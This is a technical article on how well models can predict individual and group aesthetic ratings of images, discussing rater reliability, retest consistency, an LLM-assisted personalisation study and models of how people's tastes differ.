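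The formula above follows from the variance formula. Shared taste accounts for a fraction $\sigma_s^2 / (\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{\text{rest}}^2/n)$ of the variance of the mean, and dividing the top and bottom by the variance of a single rating, then multiplying both by $n$, gives $\mathrm{ICC}_n$. This is the correlation to expect between the average ratings of two separate groups of $n$ people who rate the same images.

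Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad calculated both reliabilities for 2,000 photographs from PARA, all 4,070 from EVA and 4,000 paintings from LAPIS. Their version of the intraclass correlation counts differences in raters' strictness as part of the variation among ratings of the same image, because different people rated different images and a strict rater lowers the scores of only some of them. The last two columns below show the square roots of the two reliabilities, which are the correlations a perfect model of shared taste would reach.

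| Dataset | Raters per image | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the group mean, by the formula | Reliability of the group mean, as reported | Perfect generic model against one rating | Perfect generic model against the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARA | 26 | 0.470 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| EVA | 34 | 0.223 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| LAPIS | 23 | 0.188 | 0.842 | 0.839 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

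The small mismatches come from rounding the number of raters. The 90,000 LAPIS ratings average 22.5 per painting, and using 22.5 instead of 23 in the formula gives 0.839.

Agreement between two people rating LAPIS paintings is only 0.188, but agreement between the average ratings of two groups of 23 would be 0.84. Raising the reliability of the LAPIS averages to PARA's 0.958 would take nearly 100 raters per painting. PARA and EVA both contain photographs, but a single PARA rating is more than twice as reliable as a single EVA rating. EVA's photos come from photography contests, which may include fewer very bad ones, and its raters differ more in how generously they score.

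The contrast between groups and individuals is even sharper for photographs of everyday things. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) asked 757 people online to rate images from OASIS, a free collection of 900 photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. Each person rated 225 images from 1 to 7 for how intensely they felt beauty, and between 104 and 368 people rated each image. The researchers split the raters into two random halves, averaged each half's ratings of each image, and correlated the two sets of averages. Across 1,000 splits, the correlation averaged 0.976 and never fell below 0.971.

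One person's ratings correlated with another's at 0.40 on average. The correlation varied a lot between pairs (standard deviation 0.16), and some pairs had opposite tastes. Both results come from the same ratings, and the formula connects them. Each image's average rating explained 36% of the variance in individual ratings. Putting 0.36 into the formula, with half-groups of 52 to 184 people, gives reliabilities between 0.97 and 0.99.

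All this assumes that one rater's private taste is unrelated to another's. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that some of the raters share. In the OASIS data, the men's averages and the women's averages correlated at 0.94, a little below the 0.976 for random halves. Much of the disagreement came from photographs of nude couples. For 12 of the 14 such photographs, the women's average was more than one point higher than the men's. A generic model of the women in this crowd would learn that preference, unlike a generic model of the men.

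### Why a model that sees only the image errs less on the average

The calculations so far concern perfect models and correlations. Chen and colleagues proved a related result about error that holds for any model whose only input is the image. Such a model's error on the average rating is never larger than its average error on the individual ratings.

Let $n$ people give an image the ratings $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with mean $\bar r$, and let the model predict $x$. The model can't tell the raters apart, so $x$ is the same for all of them. Since $x$ is also the mean of $n$ copies of itself,

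$$x - \bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}(x - r_p).$$

The error on the average is the mean of the individual errors, with their signs. When some ratings lie above $x$ and others below, positive and negative errors cancel in the sum. Taking absolute values first prevents any cancelling, so the result can only be larger or the same:

$$|x - \bar r| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}|x - r_p|.$$

This is true of every image, so it is true of the mean error over a whole test set.

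Three people scored one photograph in PARA 4, 3.5 and 2.5. A model that predicts 3 is off by 0.33 from their average score and by a mean of 0.67 from their individual scores. A model that predicts 5 is off by 1.67 on both measures, because all three scores are below 5 and no errors cancel. The two errors are equal only when no scores lie on opposite sides of the prediction.

Chen and colleagues also state the result for predicted distributions. They treat one person's rating as a distribution with all its weight on a single score. The same argument applies to any error measure that obeys the triangle inequality, including the earth mover's distance used to train NIMA.

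With squared errors, the difference between the two tasks has an exact size:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}(x - r_p)^2 = (x - \bar r)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}(r_p - \bar r)^2.$$

The last term measures how far the raters' scores spread around their mean. It doesn't contain $x$, so no prediction can reduce it. For the three scores it is 0.39, the squared error that even a perfect prediction of the average would have on these individuals.

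The inequality is about the size of errors, and it doesn't carry over to correlations. Suppose two people rate a pair of photographs 3 and 4, and a third rates them 5 and 1. The averages are 3.67 and 3. A model that ranks the second photograph higher agrees with two of the three people but gets the order of the averages wrong. Real ratings rarely behave like this, but researchers still have to measure a gap in Spearman correlations, because they can't infer it from the inequality.

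### What happened in the tests

Chen and colleagues measured this difference on PARA and LAPIS. They held back 3,000 photographs and 2,358 paintings, and used the same held-back images to test predictions of average ratings and of individual ratings. Earlier researchers often trained the generic part of a model on some images, then tested the personalised version on individual raters' scores for images that might have been among them, which can make a model look better than it is.

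A generic model's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.875 with the average ratings of the PARA photographs and 0.570 with individual ratings. On LAPIS, the correlations were 0.806 and 0.384.

The reliabilities give a rough estimate of the drop. If a generic model's mistakes are unrelated to anyone's private taste or noise, moving from averages to single ratings multiplies its correlation by $\sqrt{\mathrm{ICC}/\mathrm{ICC}_n}$. For LAPIS that predicts $0.806 \times \sqrt{0.188/0.839} = 0.38$, almost exactly what Chen and colleagues found. For PARA it predicts 0.61, and the actual figure is 0.570. The reliabilities come from a subset of each dataset and the calculation is meant for ordinary correlations, so the close match on LAPIS is partly luck. Still, averaging alone accounts for nearly all of the drop on paintings and most of it on photographs.

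Chen and colleagues then added a profile of the rater to the input and trained on individual ratings. To predict an average rating, they gave the model the average profile of all the training raters. It predicted averages about as well as the generic model, with a few exceptions on LAPIS. It predicted individual ratings better than PIAA-MIR and PIAA-ICI, two earlier personalised models that are first trained on averages. Models trained only on averages did much worse on individuals than the personalised models did.

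They explain this asymmetry geometrically. If half of an image's raters are women, the average profile contains the entry "half female", while each actual rater is either male or female. Average profiles always lie between individual ones, so a model trained on individuals interpolates between cases it has seen when it predicts for a group. A model trained on groups has to extrapolate to predict for an individual, which machine learning models generally do less well. This explanation is plausible but not proven, since the inequality above covers only models that give every rater the same prediction.

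Chen and colleagues changed the training by drawing random groups of raters for each image, from two people up to everyone who had rated it, and training the model on each group's average rating and average profile. The model predicted averages as well as before, and its correlation with individual ratings rose by up to 44%. An average of two people keeps half the variance from their private taste and noise, while an average of 25 keeps a twenty-fifth. Small groups also have more varied profiles, so the model can learn how different kinds of rater depart from the average.

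Some of that gain may have little to do with taste in pictures, because the raters in these tests had also appeared in the training data. A LAPIS profile includes nationality, age, education and eleven scores for interest in and knowledge of art, which is probably enough to single out many of the raters. A model could use the profile to identify a rater and learn that this person gives low scores. Performance varied widely when Chen and colleagues tested on kinds of people they had left out of training.

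### Pooled and separate correlations

Knowing that a rater tends to give low scores improves a model's rank correlation only if the researcher pools scores from different raters. Suppose a strict rater gives three images 1, 2 and 3, and a generous one gives them 4, 5 and 6. A model that ignores the images and always predicts 2 for the strict rater and 5 for the generous one gets a pooled Spearman correlation of 0.88, even though it can't rank the images for either rater.

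Ryu and Yanaka (2026) noticed in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* that adjustments of this kind can raise the pooled correlations reported on PARA, so they scored each person separately and averaged the results. Hayashi and colleagues did the same for the 129 raters of XPASS-Vis.

Chen and colleagues don't state in their main text whether they pooled all raters or scored each one separately, but their results look more like pooling. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad found that a rater's average departure from the crowd, measured on other images, explains 18% of what the image means leave unexplained in PARA and 19% in LAPIS. Removing that part raises the reliability of a single rating to about 0.52 for PARA and 0.22 for LAPIS. If Chen and colleagues had scored each rater separately, their generic model should have reached about 0.64 on individuals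 in PARA and 0.41 in LAPIS. It reached 0.570 and 0.384, which are closer to the 0.61 and 0.38 predicted for pooling. Several of them also worked on the LAPIS paper, where the scores are pooled. This evidence isn't conclusive. The choice of method matters more for the gains from profiles than for the gap itself, since a model that sees only the image can't learn raters' offsets.

### How much of the gap a better model could close

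If averaging alone would produce the drop from 0.806 to 0.384, the generic model is already doing as well as it can. That doesn't mean personalised models are only fitting noise, because the Spearman-Brown formula treats private taste and noise alike. It gives the same answer whether people's ratings differ only because of noise or only because of private taste, and a better model could help only in the case of private taste.

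For the OASIS images, most of the disagreement looks stable. Brielmann and Pelli had another 59 people rate 45 of the images twice on the same day. They attribute 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to private taste and 23% to noise. These figures come from squared correlations, which understate how much people share. Without squaring, the correlations of 0.40 between two people and roughly 0.88 between one person's two ratings imply about 40% shared taste, 48% private taste and 12% noise, leaving offsets aside. Some people may have remembered their first answers, which would make the noise look too small, but noise would have to be several times larger to account for most of the disagreement.

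Stable disagreement is useful to a model only if the model can learn it, and Ryu and Yanaka tested whether models can. They recorded the numbers inside vision-language models, which accept both images and text, as the models processed each picture. For each of 200 people per dataset, they fitted a linear formula to predict the person's ratings of 100 images from those numbers. As a control, they fitted the same formulas to the images' average ratings. They then tested how well both versions ranked 50 other images in the order of the same person's ratings.

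| Qwen3-VL 4B, each person scored separately | Learned from average ratings | Learned from the person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PARA (photographs) | 0.603 | 0.611 |
| LAPIS (paintings) | 0.420 | 0.568 |

For paintings, learning from a person's own ratings improved predictions a lot. With offsets removed, a single LAPIS rating has a reliability of about 0.22, so even a perfect model of shared taste would have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.22} = 0.47$ with a typical person's ratings. The formulas that learned from that person's ratings reached 0.568, so they almost certainly picked up some private taste.

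For the photographs, by contrast, the increase was only 0.008. Both scores are below the 0.72 that a perfect generic model could reach on PARA, so a better generic model might help as much as personalisation. The PARA formulas mostly learned how people use the rating scale. Ryu and Yanaka also report $R^2$, the share of the variance in a person's ratings that the predictions explain, which falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low. It rose from 0.057 to 0.362, while the predicted order of the images barely changed.

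PARA's raters stay close to the average, so a personalised model has less individual taste to learn. When Ryu and Yanaka picked the 50 raters who agreed least with the average, learning from those raters' own ratings raised the correlation between Gemma 3 4B's predictions and their actual ratings from 0.422 to 0.463. This selection also picks out careless raters, whose ratings are hard to predict, so the small gain may understate how much private taste there is among people who disagree with the average for good reasons.

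## How far people agree with themselves

Someone who gives a photograph a 4 today may give it a 3 next week. The size of such changes limits how accurately any model can predict that person's ratings. Researchers measure the changes with a retest, in which the same person rates the same images a second time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is called the retest reliability.

### The ceiling on a model of one person

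A correlation ignores offsets, and the rest of a person's rating is a stable value plus noise. Write $v_i = s_i + t_{pi}$ for the stable value, which combines shared and private taste. The person's two ratings of an image have $v_i$ in common and differ only in their noise, so the retest reliability is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

Now suppose a model predicts the ratings from one of the two occasions. It can't know the noise, so any correlation with the ratings has to come from the stable values. With $\hat r$ for the predictions,

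$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat r, r) = \mathrm{corr}(\hat r, v)\,\sqrt{R} \;\le\; \sqrt{R}.$$

A perfect model has a correlation of 1 with the stable values, so its correlation with the observed ratings can be at most $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the retest reliability. In the equal-variance crowd, $R$ is 0.67, which gives a ceiling of 0.82.

A model can predict someone's ratings better than the person's own earlier ratings do. Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995) explained why in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*. Comparing two ratings includes the noise in both, while comparing a rating with the person's true opinion includes the noise in only one. They ran an early film recommendation service by email and asked 100 users to rate the same films again after six weeks. Of the 22 who replied, three had evidently sent in copies of their old answers. The other 19 had a retest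 correlation of 0.83, which puts the ceiling for predicting their ratings at 0.91. The service's best algorithm reached 0.62, so noise in the ratings was not its main limitation.

The formula assumes that the noise on the two occasions is unrelated. The ceiling is too high if people remember their earlier answers, and it can be too low if their mood changes between sessions. If someone is in the mood for bleak landscapes only during the first session, the difference between sessions counts as noise. But a model trained on ratings from the first session could learn the mood and use it to predict other ratings from that session. A model can also score above the ceiling by chance when the test has few images.

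Builders of recommender systems call this limit the magic barrier. Jasberg (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, notes that when a prediction differs from a person's rating, it isn't clear whether the system was wrong or the person's answer happened to vary. For squared error, the barrier is the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which remains even when the model is perfect.

### How consistent raters are

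Retest correlations for pictures mostly lie between 0.55 and 0.75. Several of the correlations below come from earlier experiments reviewed in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017) and *Beautiful secrets*. The correlations for *SCUT-FBP* (2015), a dataset of face photographs, come from 20 people who gave ratings in three rounds.

| What people rated | Time between ratings | Retest correlation | Ceiling | Source |
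|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | six weeks | 0.83 | 0.91 | Hill and colleagues |
| Faces | one week | 0.74 | 0.86 | Pugach and colleagues |
| Faces | not given | 0.73 | 0.85 | *SCUT-FBP* |
| Real-world scenes | not given | 0.71 | 0.84 | *Beautiful secrets* |
| Abstract images | not given | 0.67 | 0.82 | *Beautiful secrets* |
| Geometric shapes | about five months | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.77 to 0.84 | Pugach and colleagues |

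The group's combined ratings repeat much better than those of its members. In *SCUT-FBP*, the combined ratings from different rounds correlated at 0.97.

Some people rate images far more consistently than others. *Beautiful secrets* describes a study by Tractinsky and colleagues in which people rated 50 images twice. The median retest correlation was 0.60, but individual correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.90. Predictions of the most consistent person's ratings therefore had a ceiling of 0.95, while the least consistent person's ratings had no stable pattern to predict. The images appeared for only half a second, which probably added noise.

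Differences between raters' retest correlations slightly lower the ceiling for scores averaged over people. A rater's ceiling is the square root of their retest correlation. Suppose half the raters have a retest correlation of 0.25 and half have 0.81. The mean correlation is 0.53, which would give a ceiling of 0.73. But the two groups' ceilings are 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.70.

### The ceilings for XPASS-Vis

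XPASS-Vis has retest figures for all three of its image types. Hayashi and colleagues randomly picked 12 images of each type for every rater and showed them twice during the two weeks allowed for the work.

| | Agreement between two raters | Retest correlation | Ceiling for a model of shared taste | Ceiling for a model of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Fashion | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
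| Landscape | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The agreement figures count differences in raters' strictness as disagreement, so the ceilings for shared taste are a little too low for a test that scores each rater separately. Even so, the last two columns show that people agree with themselves much more than with each other. A model that learned each person's private taste could in principle do far better than any generic model.

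The retest correlation of 0.57 in XPASS-Vis means that about two fifths of the variance in a person's ratings, leaving offsets aside, is noise. In Hönekopp's experiments on faces, noise made up only about a fifth of the total variance. Tiredness may explain some of the difference, since the XPASS-Vis raters worked for many hours.

Raters disagreed with each other most about fashion, but they were as consistent with themselves on fashion as on art, so their disagreement about clothes is mostly stable. Noisier ratings therefore can't explain why models do worst on fashion, where their best correlation is 0.37, compared with 0.54 for art.

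The averages in the table come from 129 raters, who gave roughly 1,500 repeated ratings for each kind of image. Each rater contributed only 12 of these, which is too few to say how consistent that person is. Someone whose true retest correlation is 0.57 could easily get anything between 0 and 0.86 on 12 images. Hayashi and colleagues also dropped 16 of their original 145 raters, some for unusually large differences between their first and second ratings. This probably raised the retest figures a little, and therefore the ceilings too.

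### An interview, a model and a second rating

In a test at the University of Tokyo, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi's system predicted people's ratings better than those people's own second ratings did (*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, 2026).

Thirty people in their twenties, 25 of them men, each rated 300 photographs from PARA on a scale from 1 to 5 in half steps. The photographs included portraits, animals, scenes, buildings and plants. PARA's own raters had given equal numbers of them low, medium and high scores. The researchers kept 45 photographs for testing and used the other 255 to build a model of each person.

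After rating the photographs, each person had a text conversation in Japanese with an interviewer built on a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It asked 35 questions in three rounds, covering the subjects and stories the person liked in pictures, reactions such as goosebumps, and likes and dislikes unrelated to pictures. A second program using the same model analysed each answer and noted what was worth exploring further.

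The prediction system works in four steps:

1. An image network learns PARA's average ratings and then trains further on the person's own ratings.
2. A language model receives the interview notes and the photographs whose ratings a simple trial model predicts worst. It proposes features that might explain the misses, each a short description of some property of a picture.
3. Another language model scores, from 0 to 4, how well each description fits each photograph.
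4. A set of decision trees combines these scores with the network's prediction.

The network alone had a mean absolute error of 0.561 points on the test photographs, and the full system had 0.549. The full system did better for 70% of the people, and the improvement was statistically significant ($p = 0.033$) but only about a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale.

The gain was larger on photographs that people had rated 5, where the system's error was 21% lower on average (median 12%). For most applications, predicting someone's favourites matters more than predicting the middling pictures. But only 59 of the 1,350 test ratings were 5s, and testing only on photographs rated 5 favours any system that predicts high scores more freely, even though it may do worse on photographs that it wrongly expects the person to love. A photo app doesn't know in advance which pictures are the 5s, so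 a better check would take the pictures that each system ranks highest and see how much the person likes them.

Abe and colleagues credit the interview with a crucial role. When they remove it in an appendix, the system's error is 0.552, no longer significantly better than the plain network's ($p = 0.132$). But the versions with and without the interview differ by only 0.003, and the researchers tested each against the network, not against each other. They also built ten variants of the system, with different ways of combining the features and with or without the network's prediction. The interview lowered the error only in the variant they adopted, made no difference in another, and raised it in the other eight. Participants liked the interview, and on a scale from 1 to 7 they gave an average of 5.5 to the statement that the AI understood their preferences, but this is poor evidence that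 the interview improved prediction.

The researchers compared the system with four other kinds of predictor:

- Six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all from 2024 or 2025, predicted each rating after seeing 12 of the person's ratings of similar photographs.
- The average baseline used the mean rating of the other 29 participants.
- Each participant guessed the ratings of five strangers. They saw a stranger's 255 ratings and the interview notes, summed up the stranger's taste in their own words, and then guessed the 45 test ratings with no time limit.
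- More than two weeks after the first session, each participant rated the 45 photographs again.

The system had the smallest error. The plain network also beat people's own second ratings, and the average baseline did worse than most of the AI predictors. The human guessers did worst. Abe and colleagues also compared each method with the best of the five people who had guessed each person's ratings. The system and the plain network each beat this best guesser for 22 of the 30 people. People's own second ratings did so for 14, and the average baseline for 8.

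### Are human guessers biased towards their own taste?

Abe and colleagues suggest that the human guessers did badly because their own taste interfered with their guesses. To test this, they correlated each guesser's error on a photograph (the guess minus the stranger's rating) with the difference in taste (the guesser's own rating minus the stranger's rating). The average correlation was positive for every guesser.

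This test would give a positive correlation even if people didn't project their taste onto others, though it's plausible that they do. The guesser's error and the difference in taste are both calculated by subtracting the same rating by the stranger, noise included. If the stranger scored a photograph too low that day, both go up. In the equal-variance crowd, a guesser who knew the stranger's taste perfectly would still show a correlation of 0.5. The guesser's error would be only the stranger's noise, with a variance of 1. The difference in taste would contain that same noise along with the guesser's noise and both people's private taste, with a total variance of 4. The correlation would therefore be $1/\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 0.5$.

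The researchers could avoid the problem by correlating the errors with how far the guesser's own rating is from the average rating of everyone except the guesser and the stranger, since that distance doesn't include the noise in the stranger's rating.

### What it takes to beat a person's second rating

According to the study, an AI system may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's own later ratings do. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a second rating adds its own noise. The table shows the expected squared errors for the equal-variance crowd, where the ratings to be predicted are equally noisy for every predictor.

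| Predictor | Stable taste it misses | Noise in the predictor | Noise in the target | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model of the person | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model of shared taste and half of private taste | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Model of shared taste only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The person's second rating | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A person's second rating captures all of their stable taste, but its squared error is still twice that of a perfect model. A model that captures half of the person's private taste comfortably beats the second rating, and a generic model with no information about the person ties with it. In general, a model beats the second rating whenever the variance of the stable taste it misses is smaller than the variance of the noise, so this is easier when people are less consistent. The Tokyo study used absolute errors, which change the numbers but not the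 order if the errors follow a bell curve.

A trained model also has the advantage of learning to pull its predictions towards the middle, which reduces its error because extreme ratings are partly luck. People rating a photograph a second time just say what they think. Moving each second rating a third of the way towards the person's own mean would reduce its expected squared error in the equal-variance crowd from 2 to 1.67, without any new information about the person.

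The result therefore shows only that the system's errors are smaller than the changes in people's own answers, which is useful to know for any application that would otherwise ask people the same question twice. It doesn't show that the system has complete information about the person, or better information than the person has.

The changes may be more than noise. Tastes and moods shift over two weeks, and someone who has just come back from the mountains may see a mountain photograph differently. The researchers allow for this by referring to a person's evaluation at a given moment. If people did change, their second ratings were accurate for the second session but not for the first. The model was trained and tested on ratings from the first session, so it could have captured something about a person that was no longer true two weeks later. But an application has to predict what the person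 will like next, so the second ratings are the better target for it.

Participants would also have found it harder to repeat their ratings than in an ordinary retest. Just before rating the 45 photographs again, each had made 225 guesses about how five strangers had rated the same photographs. Fatigue or the strangers' tastes could have influenced the second ratings. Participants also saw only those 45 photographs the second time, but had first seen them among 300.

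In a stricter experiment, people would rate the photographs again after an hour and after two weeks. If their ratings differed from the first ones much more after two weeks than after an hour, the additional difference would be a real change in taste.

### What moves ratings between sessions

*The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* reports seven experiments that examine several causes of change in repeated ratings. In the main experiments, people rated 75 images from 1 to 7, then rated them again later in the same session. For varied photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes, the differences between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91 points.

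**Memory.** To find out how much people were repeating old answers, the researchers gave every image a personal name, such as Rose or Fred. In one part of the experiment, people saw only the names and rated the images from memory. These ratings varied around the first rating with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, far more than ratings made with the image in view. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* reports that removing the small contribution of memory raised the standard deviation for repeated ratings from 0.91 to 1.00. Memory was a serious problem only when people rated a single image and then immediately rated it again. The differences between those ratings had a standard deviation of 0.24, which rose to 0.52 after removing the contribution of memory.

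Even after this correction, ratings changed more when people had rated more images in between. The standard deviation of the change was 0.52 with one image in between, 0.73 with nine and 1.00 with 75. More images also mean more time between the two ratings, and the experiment doesn't show which of them matters.

Showing the varied photographs in a new order made no significant difference. The standard deviation was 0.90, compared with 0.87 when the order stayed the same. Order mattered a little more when the images resembled each other. For 75 pictures from one fashion shoot, with the same model in the same outfit, each extra point given to one picture raised the rating of the next by about 0.18 points. For sunsets, the increase was 0.12 points.

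Similar images also made people less consistent with themselves overall. The standard deviation of the differences was about 1.3 for sunsets and between 1.1 and 1.2 for the fashion shoot. A generic model is also of little use in an album of near-identical pictures.

The same research team asked people to rate how squashed a set of ellipses looked, also from 1 to 7. This question has a correct answer, but the ratings changed about as much as the beauty ratings did, with a standard deviation of 0.97. Some of the noise in beauty ratings may therefore come from the difficulty of turning an impression into a number rather than from taste.

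**Exposure.** People often like things more after seeing them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. The evidence for repeated ratings of pictures points in several directions:

- In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, people rated paintings before and after comparing them in pairs. Their average liking rose from −0.32 to 0.56, although the paintings' average ratings from the two occasions correlated at 0.92.
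- In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, artworks that people had seen in an earlier session scored 3.4, compared with 3.2 for new ones.
- *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* found no exposure effect on the liking of portraits in an experiment with 24 people.
- In the experiments on repeated beauty ratings, sunsets lost about 0.2 points on later viewings and the fashion pictures gained about 0.1.

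A shift that affects all images equally leaves the retest correlation unchanged but increases the absolute differences that the Tokyo researchers measured.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, showed 40 people photographs of architecture twice, with a two-minute break, and recorded their brain activity. The share of photographs that people called beautiful stayed the same, but individual answers may still have changed, because one person's switch from yes to no can cancel another's from no to yes. The later part of the brain's response to ordinary photographs, which researchers associate with sustained attention, was weaker the second time.

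Pugach and colleagues asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank sets of eight paintings or photographs by preference, and to do so again two weeks later. They measured how many places the pictures moved on average, which would be 2.6 if people ranked at random.

| Group | Average places moved per picture |
|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 6 | 2.1 |
| Children aged 7 to 9 | 1.2 |
| Adolescents | 1.3 |
| Undergraduates | 1.1 |
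| Adults over 30 | 1.2 |
| Older adults (average age 74) | 1.7 |

Every group's rankings were more consistent than chance, but even the undergraduates moved each picture by about one place out of eight. The groups had only 9 to 16 members, and the pictures within each set were alike, which tends to make rankings less stable. The Tokyo participants were close in age to the undergraduates, so an unusually changeable time of life can't explain their inconsistency.

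Without a retest on the same day, we can't tell from the rankings how much of the movement came from the two weeks. In an older study by Sadacca, cited by Pugach and colleagues, high school students were often more consistent across different tasks within one session than on the same task a week apart. That would suggest that something about the day affects people's answers, although Sadacca reported that some students lacked motivation. The earlier table suggests that time matters less, since correlations for shapes after five months were nearly as high as those for faces after one week. That comparison is rough because the people and images differed. Park and colleagues, also cited by Pugach and colleagues, deliberately shifted people's preferences for faces and landscapes, and the shifts had disappeared a week later.

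## The forms that differences in taste take

Two groups of people can have the same amounts of shared taste, private taste and noise, yet one can be much harder to predict, depending on whether each person's departures from the average follow a pattern. Higashi distinguishes three forms that private taste could take. With reweighting, everyone prefers the same end of every quality, and people differ only in how much each quality counts for them. With reversal, some people prefer the opposite end, so a feature that most people see as a merit counts against the picture for them. With single-image reactions, a person likes or dislikes one picture for a reason that doesn't apply to any other.

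### Five paintings and one quality

Suppose five paintings differ only in how figurative they are, from fully abstract (−1) to fully realistic (+1). Each person rates a painting by multiplying its position by a personal weight and adding 4. Someone with a weight of 3 strongly prefers realistic paintings, and someone with a weight of −1 prefers abstract ones. The ratings have no noise or personal offsets.

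The first crowd is an example of reweighting, with four people at a weight of 0.5 and the fifth at 3. The second is an example of reversal, with four people at 1.5 and the fifth at −1.

| Position of the painting | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating in both crowds | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| First crowd, four people | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| First crowd, fifth person | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
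| Second crowd, four people | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| Second crowd, fifth person | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

The two crowds have the same average ratings, the same variances of shared and private taste (0.5 each), and the same mean absolute error for the average baseline (0.48 points). They differ only in how people rank the paintings. In the first crowd, the average baseline ranks the paintings correctly for all five people. In the second, it ranks them exactly backwards for the fifth person, so an app that sorted by average rating would put this person's least favourite painting at the top.

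The average baseline predicts reversed tastes badly, but a personalised model can learn them easily. If the fifth person rates the most abstract painting 5 and the most realistic one 3, the weight must be −1, which determines the other three ratings.

Another person might agree with the average except about the second painting, which they rate 6 because it looks like a grandmother's kitchen. Their ratings of the two extreme paintings, 3 and 5, match the average, so those ratings don't help predict the 6. If all private taste in a crowd were like this, no model could learn it from ratings of other pictures.

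### Four models and a test on new people

Higashi turned the three forms into computer models and compared how well they predict the tastes of people whose ratings were not used in training. Every model represents image $i$ by a list of eight numbers, $f_i$. For artworks and photographs, the models compute these numbers from the output of CLIP, an image network trained on pictures and their captions. The crowd's weights on the eight numbers are $w_0$, and the models differ in what can change for each person $p$.

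| Model | Predicted rating | What can differ between people |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | $w_0 \cdot f_i + b_0$ | nothing |
| Reweighting | $(w_0 \odot m_p) \cdot f_i + b_p$, with every $m_p > 0$ | how much each number counts |
| Reversal | $(w_0 + v_p) \cdot f_i + b_p$ | also whether a number counts for or against |
| Single-image | $(w_0 + v_p) \cdot f_i + b_p + u_{pi}$ | also a separate adjustment for each image |

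The symbol $\odot$ means that each of the crowd's weights gets its own multiplier. Multipliers above zero can strengthen or weaken a weight but can't change its sign. The constants $b_0$ and $b_p$ set the general level of the predictions. Higashi rescaled each person's ratings to the same mean and spread before training, so differences in people's average ratings and in how they use the scale have no effect.

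One network condenses a few of a person's ratings into four numbers, and a second network turns those into that person's weights and adjustments. Higashi repeatedly split each person's ratings at random and trained the networks to predict one part from the other. For the test, he divided the raters into ten groups and predicted each group's ratings with a model trained only on the other nine. The average baseline also left out the group being predicted. Including a person's own ratings in the average would have raised its correlation by about 0.03, as much as some of the gains from personalisation.

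Each model can do everything the previous one can. If adding freedom beyond a certain model doesn't improve predictions for new people, the differences between people probably have the form that model allows.

### For faces, reweighting is enough

The clearest result comes from attractiveness ratings of 102 faces. The average baseline correlated at 0.590 with a new person's ratings. With 20 of that person's ratings, the reweighting model reached 0.622 on the remaining faces, and allowing reversal added only 0.001. The biggest difference between raters was whether they preferred male or female faces.

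Higashi also tested faces that neither the model nor the person had seen. The reweighting model still beat a generic prediction from the image, by 0.441 to 0.416. The single-image model fell to 0.203 because its adjustments for particular faces did not help with other faces.

The 60 people who rated 5,500 faces agreed so much that personalisation barely improved predictions. The average baseline reached 0.777, and the reweighting model reached 0.778 with 500 of a person's ratings. Allowing reversal added 0.006. The largest gain from reversal in any face data, 0.018, came from an experiment in which people placed faces close together on a screen if their personalities seemed similar. Higashi can't yet explain either gain, and the second provides little evidence about liking because it concerns impressions of personality.

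### Paintings, photographs and jokes

The gains from personalisation were much larger for paintings. With 100 ratings from a new person, the correlation on LAPIS rose from 0.432 for the shared-weights model to 0.554 for the reweighting model, a gain of 0.123 before rounding. Allowing reversal raised the correlation to 0.575. Even 20 ratings gave a gain of 0.092.

The last column of the table below shows how often the reversal model picked the right image from a pair with nearly equal average ratings. The average baseline is right about half the time on such pairs. Choosing between the two images is like choosing among several good pictures of the same beach.

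| Dataset | Ratings used per person | Gain from reweighting | Further gain from reversal | Near-ties predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 faces | 20 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 59% |
| 5,500 faces | 500 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 58% |
| AADB photographs | 100 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 66% |
| EVA photographs | 100 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 59% |
| LAPIS artworks | 100 | 0.123 | 0.021 | 63% |
| Jester jokes | 50 | 0.056 | 0.004 | 54% |

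The 66% for AADB probably overstates the role of personal taste. Each AADB photograph has only five ratings, so two photographs with equal averages may differ in how much people in general like them, and a good generic model could pick the more popular one.

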